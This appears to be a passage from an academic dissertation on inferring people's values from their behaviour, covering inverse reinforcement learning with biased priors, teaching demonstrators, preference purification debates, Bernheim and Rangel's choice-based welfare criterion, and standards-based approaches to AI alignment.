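Suppose that of three thrifty diners, two leave no tip and one leaves a small tip, and that of six generous diners, two leave a small tip and four leave a large one. An observer who knows which diners in this sample are thrifty and which are generous compares two models. Both models predict that thrifty people leave nothing two thirds of the time and a small tip otherwise, but their predictions for generous people differ.

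| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generous diner leaves a small tip | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that a generous diner leaves a large tip | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of all nine tips, given each diner's type | 64/19,683 | 16/19,683 |
| Probability of all nine types, given each diner's tip | 1/8 | 4/27 |

Model 1 predicts the tips four times as well. To infer types from tips, the observer applies Bayes' rule, with thrifty and generous equally likely beforehand. Both models identify the type with certainty when there is no tip or a large one, so only the three small tips matter. Under model 1, a small tip is equally likely to come from either type, which gives (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under model 2, it comes from a generous diner with probability 2/3. One of the three small tips came from a thrifty diner and two from generous ones, which gives (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. Model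 2 therefore infers the types better. (The dissertation prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 8/81, or about 0.099, and reverse the conclusion.)

Model 2 scores higher in this example because its error happens to compensate for an error in the observer's prior. Two thirds of these diners are generous, but the observer's prior is one half. With the right prior, model 1, which is the better predictor, would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 only 16/125 (0.128). Improving one part of an inference can make the result worse when another part is wrong, and an observer who doesn't know people's values rarely has the right prior.

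Milli encountered this problem in data from an experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid towards a goal. The grid had tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or lost the player 2 points, and a simulated robot had to infer which colours were safe. Some participants only played for points. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and they often took detours or walked repeatedly over safe tiles to show which colours were safe. The wish to teach is itself a hidden influence, because an observer unaware of it could think that these participants enjoyed walking on those tiles.

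*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), the paper behind this part of the dissertation, proves that mistaking an ordinary player for a teacher is worse than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary player. A robot that assumes people are only playing does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary player, because the teacher is trying to help that robot. A robot that assumes people are teaching may read meaning into an ordinary player's moves that isn't there.

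With the real participants, the robot that assumed ordinary play did slightly better even when people were teaching, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that only 70% of the teachers fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. Milli then tried a model in which people teach with half their moves. It predicted the teachers' moves far better than either original model, but a robot using it inferred the rewards no more accurately.

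Long-term goals can also mislead an observer who chooses models by their predictive accuracy. Suppose a woman practises scales on 199 evenings and gives a concert on the next. A model in which she loves scales and will always practise is right on 99.5% of evenings. A model in which she wants to give the concert, but which wrongly predicts that she will take two evenings off, is right on only 99%. The observer would choose the first model and conclude that she would keep practising if the concert were cancelled.

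### What varied environments add

Observing the same person in several environments does more to narrow down the reward than observing them for longer in one. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch worked out how far this goes in 2021. As Skalse describes their setting, the demonstrator maximises causal entropy, which leads to the softmax formula, and the reward depends only on the state and the action. Rearranging that formula gives

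r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

The observer knows every term on the right except V, the value of each state. Any choice of V yields a reward that fits the behaviour, which is the usual shaping ambiguity. In a second environment the transition probabilities, the policy and V all change, but r stays the same, so the observer can equate the two expressions for r. With ten states and three actions, this gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values. If the transitions differ enough, the solution is unique apart from a constant added to the reward.

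Locking the park gate creates a second environment in which to observe the woman who walks home through the park. If she takes another road instead of pushing at the gate, the observer can reject the reward function that gave her 4.5 for walking towards the park.

The equations assume that a softmax planner produces the behaviour in both environments from one fixed reward. A norm that is equally strong in both becomes part of r, as it did for Omar. The anti-rational twin also still fits the behaviour, because −p(−R) equals p(R) whatever the transition probabilities are. In the extreme case of H, the turns before and after a press of X amount to two environments. The observer has complete data on both, but the three accounts of what H wants still fit equally well.

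Varied environments help more when the observer can restrict the planner to a family with a few unknown numbers. The observer could not separate the woman's monthly enjoyment of the garden from her patience using only her choice between the car and the garden. If the observer also learns that one month in the garden is worth 1 unit to her, and she discounts in the ordinary way, her γ must be 0.98.

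A third choice can then test the model. With these numbers, a twelve-month lease should be worth about 10.8 units to her. If it is worth only 8, no ordinary discount factor fits all three choices. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.69 and δ = 0.986 does fit them, which would mean that she is present-biased and undervalues the later months. She may instead discount in the ordinary way, with γ = 0.98, but enjoy a garden less when she knows she will have to give it up. An adviser who believed the first explanation would encourage her to take the lease at a price of 9, and one who believed the second would advise against it.

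## The cafeteria cake: whether there are values beneath the influences

The two advisers disagree about what a garden lease is worth to the woman, but both assume that it has a definite worth to her. Every correction for a hidden influence similarly assumes that a preference remains once the observer removes the effect of the audience, the craving or the norm. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that sometimes there may be no preference left. Their example is Joe, who eats in a cafeteria that offers cream cake and fruit. He takes whichever is displayed more prominently on the counter, and would pay a little extra for it.

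Suppose Joe chooses by softmax with σ equal to 1 and takes whichever item is at the front 88% of the time. An observer who records the display will infer that cake is worth 2 units more than fruit when cake is at the front, and 2 units less when fruit is. In the tipping example, recording the diner's audience gave a separate estimate for the visits she made alone, which could be taken as her own valuation. There is no such estimate for Joe, because any arrangement of the counter is a display. The observer could average the two estimates and call Joe indifferent, but he isn't indifferent in front of either display. The average describes him only if he already has a taste that the two displays shift by equal amounts in opposite directions, and whether he has one is in dispute.

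A well-known experiment has the same form. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

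### The inner rational agent

Economists who study psychological influences on choice often treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Inverse reinforcement learning with a biased planner has the same structure, with the mistakes in the planner and the purified preferences in the reward function.

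Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They test the idea by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. If Joe has a hidden preference between cake and fruit, SuperReasoner's choices should reveal it.

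SuperReasoner knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank the two, he also has to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that a correct formula for this exists. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he can follow it without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be odd to call that Joe's real preference.

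Infante and colleagues argue against treating System 2, the deliberate side of Peysakhovich's dieters, as the inner agent. They say deliberation evolved after the automatic processes, as an addition to them, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

They accept that some choices are mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers who overpay have presumably made a mistake. They also think a two-system model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Their criticism applies to cases like the cake, where a person has good reasons for either choice.

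Infante and colleagues stipulate that SuperReasoner can't decide, so their argument shows only that a person might have no underlying preference between cake and fruit. Another Joe, with stronger feelings about his health, might have a SuperReasoner who always takes the fruit. But even the possibility is a problem for an observer. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't identify a person's reward function, whereas Infante and colleagues suggest that for some pairs of options there may be no fact to identify. A Bayesian observer can't consider this, because every reward function in the prior ranks cake above fruit, below it, or exactly equal to it.

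### Joe in front of the mirror

*On the Econ within* (Hausman, 2016) questioned the critique and divided it into three objections: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policies should make it easier for people to choose, instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. Hausman described a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. He argued that we can infer that this Joe prefers fruit without supposing that an inner agent has weighed everything up.

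In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe Joe in more detail. He values health, but also small pleasures and some spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he might equally regret having to eat fruit if he found he had brought too little money for cake. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self doesn't help, since his idea of his true self may also change with the setting.

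An observer could investigate whether Joe's regrets are really so evenly balanced. If he regretted the cake even in the cafeteria, and never regretted fruit anywhere, Hausman's inference would look sound. If his regrets depended on the setting, as Infante and colleagues imagine, they would be no better a guide to his values than his choice of lunch.

A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. It argues that a structural account can explain purification without an inner agent. This answers the complaint about psychology, since an observer can check attitudes for consistency without describing a hidden reasoner. However, consistency alone wouldn't settle Joe's case, because he could become consistent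 by always taking cake or always taking fruit.

Sugden develops the critique in his book *The Community of Advantage*, and Thoma (2020) calls that version powerful. Sugden instead proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without asking what preferences lie behind their choices. On that view, the cafeteria should offer both items and let Joe choose, but a machine acting on Joe's behalf sometimes has to choose for him.

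For such cases, Infante and colleagues suggest what they call regularisation. If a doctor treating an unconscious patient has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey, the doctor can reasonably fit a consistent model to them to reach a decision. An economist studying unemployment does something similar when assigning one home to somebody who has two addresses. Neither has discovered a hidden fact about the person, and an inferred reward function could be treated the same way. It would help a machine choose Joe's lunch when he is away, but it wouldn't justify removing the cake from his tray on the grounds that he really prefers fruit.

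### Ranking only what the choices agree on

An observer could also stop looking for a preference behind the choices and use only the choices that agree. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, make this precise. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an ancillary condition, a feature such as the display that may affect the choice but that the observer treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. Their central definition is:

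x P* y if the person never chooses y in any welfare-relevant situation where x is also available

P* ranks neither cake nor fruit above the other for Joe, because he sometimes takes each when the other is available. If he never takes a stale roll when either is available, P* ranks both above the roll. Suppose one person valued the mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser. In both roles she would choose the mug over $3 and $8 over the mug, so P* ranks those pairs. Only sums between her two valuations are unranked against the mug. This gap narrows as the influence weakens, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the standard one as inconsistencies shrink.

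The ranking also cannot run in a circle. Suppose cake beat fruit, fruit beat the roll and the roll beat cake. Offered all three, the person could choose none of them, because she never takes an option when one that beats it is available. But she does choose something, so the circle is impossible.

Under a softmax model of noisy choice, every option has some chance of being chosen, so a rule that relies on "never" would leave all the options unranked. An observer with real data would need a looser rule, such as ranking x above y if the person chooses x more than half the time in every situation that offers only those two.

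The observer also has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the option, but the moment at which Joe chooses is an ancillary condition because it would not. They treat hunger as part of the person's circumstances, so they don't count an appetite that changes from day to day as an inconsistency.

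If too much remains unranked, Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices where evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. For example, an American who steps into a London street after looking only to the left has not chosen to be hit by a car. They would also exclude an addict's choices near drug cues, where they believe repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward. These exclusions depend on a theory of error, but a narrower one than purification requires, because Bernheim and Rangel don't replace the excluded choices with what an ideal reasoner would do. When most or all of somebody's choices are suspect, as may happen with dementia, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound.

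They reject letting people settle conflicts by choosing between their own choices. That choice, like the others, is made at a particular time and in a particular setting. Giving it priority would need a justification, and appealing to a further choice to justify it leads to a regress.

### What people want to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from most animals in having second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. He described an addict who wants the drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. When this addict takes the drug, he gives in to a force he doesn't accept as his own. Another addict has the same craving and is happy with it. The two may take the drug equally often, and a record of their drug use would not distinguish them.

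On this account, an influence is alien if the person rejects it on reflection. This is close to defining values as what the demonstrator would endorse, and it explains why an observer might subtract a craving but not a mother's love for her child, though both strongly affect behaviour. It only partly resolves Joe's case, because he may well agree that the order of the dishes shouldn't decide his lunch, but neither he nor an observer can tell from this whether he prefers cake.

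### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences are the right target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and they model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, such as health and pleasure. She then tries to combine these evaluations into a ranking, in a way that depends on the context, and finally acts on the result. The second step may leave some options unranked. For example, somebody choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may prefer neither and yet not consider them equal.

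This fits Joe rather well. He can have stable values even if he has no stable preference between cake and fruit, because the display affects how he combines them. A machine that had learned his values could tell him what each lunch offers, but it could not calculate which lunch was right.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function is adequate for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, such as buying groceries. They propose that a machine that helps someone over years and in many settings should instead be aligned with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. The raters who compare chatbots' answers already apply something similar, since they judge whether an answer is good of its kind rather than what is best for the user's life.

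*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the developer collects the raters' judgements once, so the chatbot keeps following them while its users and their society change. An agreed standard could also go out of date unless people keep renegotiating it.

### The guest, the smoker and the drinker

The behaviour of these three people would mislead an ordinary observer. A guest dislikes his dinner but praises it and asks for more. A smoker wants to quit but keeps smoking. A drinker drinks heavily every evening, knows the risks and has no wish to stop.

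| Approach | Polite guest | Smoker who wants to quit | Contented drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Likes the dish | Values smoking | Values drinking |
| Unambiguous choice | Dish unranked, unless the host's feelings count as part of the option | Unranked, unless the observer excludes choices near cues | Values drinking |
| Reflective endorsement | Dislikes the dish; values courtesy if he endorses it | Values not smoking | Values drinking |
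| Standards for an assistant | Serve him something else without embarrassing him | Help her quit in ways she accepts | Depends on the standard people agree on |

The last row shows what plausible standards might require, since the proposal itself doesn't settle individual cases.

The guest never orders this dish in restaurants but chooses it at his host's table. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for excluding choices doesn't help, because he knows what he is eating. If the observer treats the host's presence as ancillary, the choices conflict. If the host's pleasure is part of the option, they don't, because the guest prefers a bad dinner with a happy host to a better one with an offended host. Endorsement handles his case more naturally, because the observer can ask about the food and the courtesy separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly distinguish following a norm because it is convenient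 from holding it as part of one's values. A guest who would gladly drop the pretence is following the norm for convenience, while one who would be ashamed to hurt his host holds it as a value.

The smoker's case produces the most agreement, provided she does more than talk about quitting. Suppose she throws away her cigarettes every morning and buys more when she passes a bar. If the observer excludes the purchases near the bar, her remaining choices favour quitting, as does her second-order desire. But if she also smokes on calm mornings at home, her choices conflict even after that exclusion, while the endorsement view still counts smoking as alien to her.

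The approaches differ on the drinker. He buys his whisky on quiet Monday mornings and is glad to be a drinker, so drinking is among his values whether we judge by what he chooses or by what he endorses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings without becoming better informed. They acknowledge that it is hard to say which changes of values are legitimate. An assistant's standards could require it to answer his questions about liver disease honestly and still buy his whisky, or to refuse to buy it.

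Leaving this to negotiation is risky. The Saudi husbands underestimated one another's support for women's work. If they had negotiated an assistant's standards in public, they might have agreed to forbid it from helping their wives find jobs. The standards would then have included the norm that the observer wanted to separate from the husbands' values.

### When norms shape reflection

The endorsement view faces a related objection, because people learn from others what to approve of in themselves. Omar, the husband who grew up with the norm against women's work, may reflect carefully and endorse his guilt. The drinker's friends may all admire a man who can hold his drink. The smoker's wish to quit could come from the disapproval of non-smokers. If so, an observer who trusts that wish will mistake a norm for her values, and her enjoyment of smoking for an impulse that isn't really hers.

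Asking for another round of reflection doesn't solve this. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority. An observer also faces a practical problem, because what people say about their desires is behaviour too, and an audience can influence it just as it influences tipping.

Endorsement can still count for something when a norm has shaped it. All values come from somewhere, and a woman who learned to care about equality from her mother may hold that value firmly. A reasonable test is whether a person still endorses a value once she understands how she came to hold it. John Christman proposed a condition of this kind in 1991, under which a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to it.

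An observer could combine this with Bernheim and Rangel's approach and count only what a person endorses in every suitable setting. The smoker could visit a clinic, spend time with friends who smoke, and read about how attitudes to smoking have changed, and consider each time whether she wants to quit. If she always does, disapproval from the people around her is a poor explanation for her wish. If she wants to quit at the clinic but is content to smoke among her friends, she is in the same position as Joe, and there may be no further fact about which she values.

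The test works least well for Omar. He may know exactly where his guilt came from and be grateful for his upbringing, since it also taught him how to judge such things. Hearing that most of his neighbours disagree with the norm might change his mind, but if it doesn't, then on the endorsement view his guilt is one of his values. It still wouldn't follow that a machine should help him keep his wife at home.
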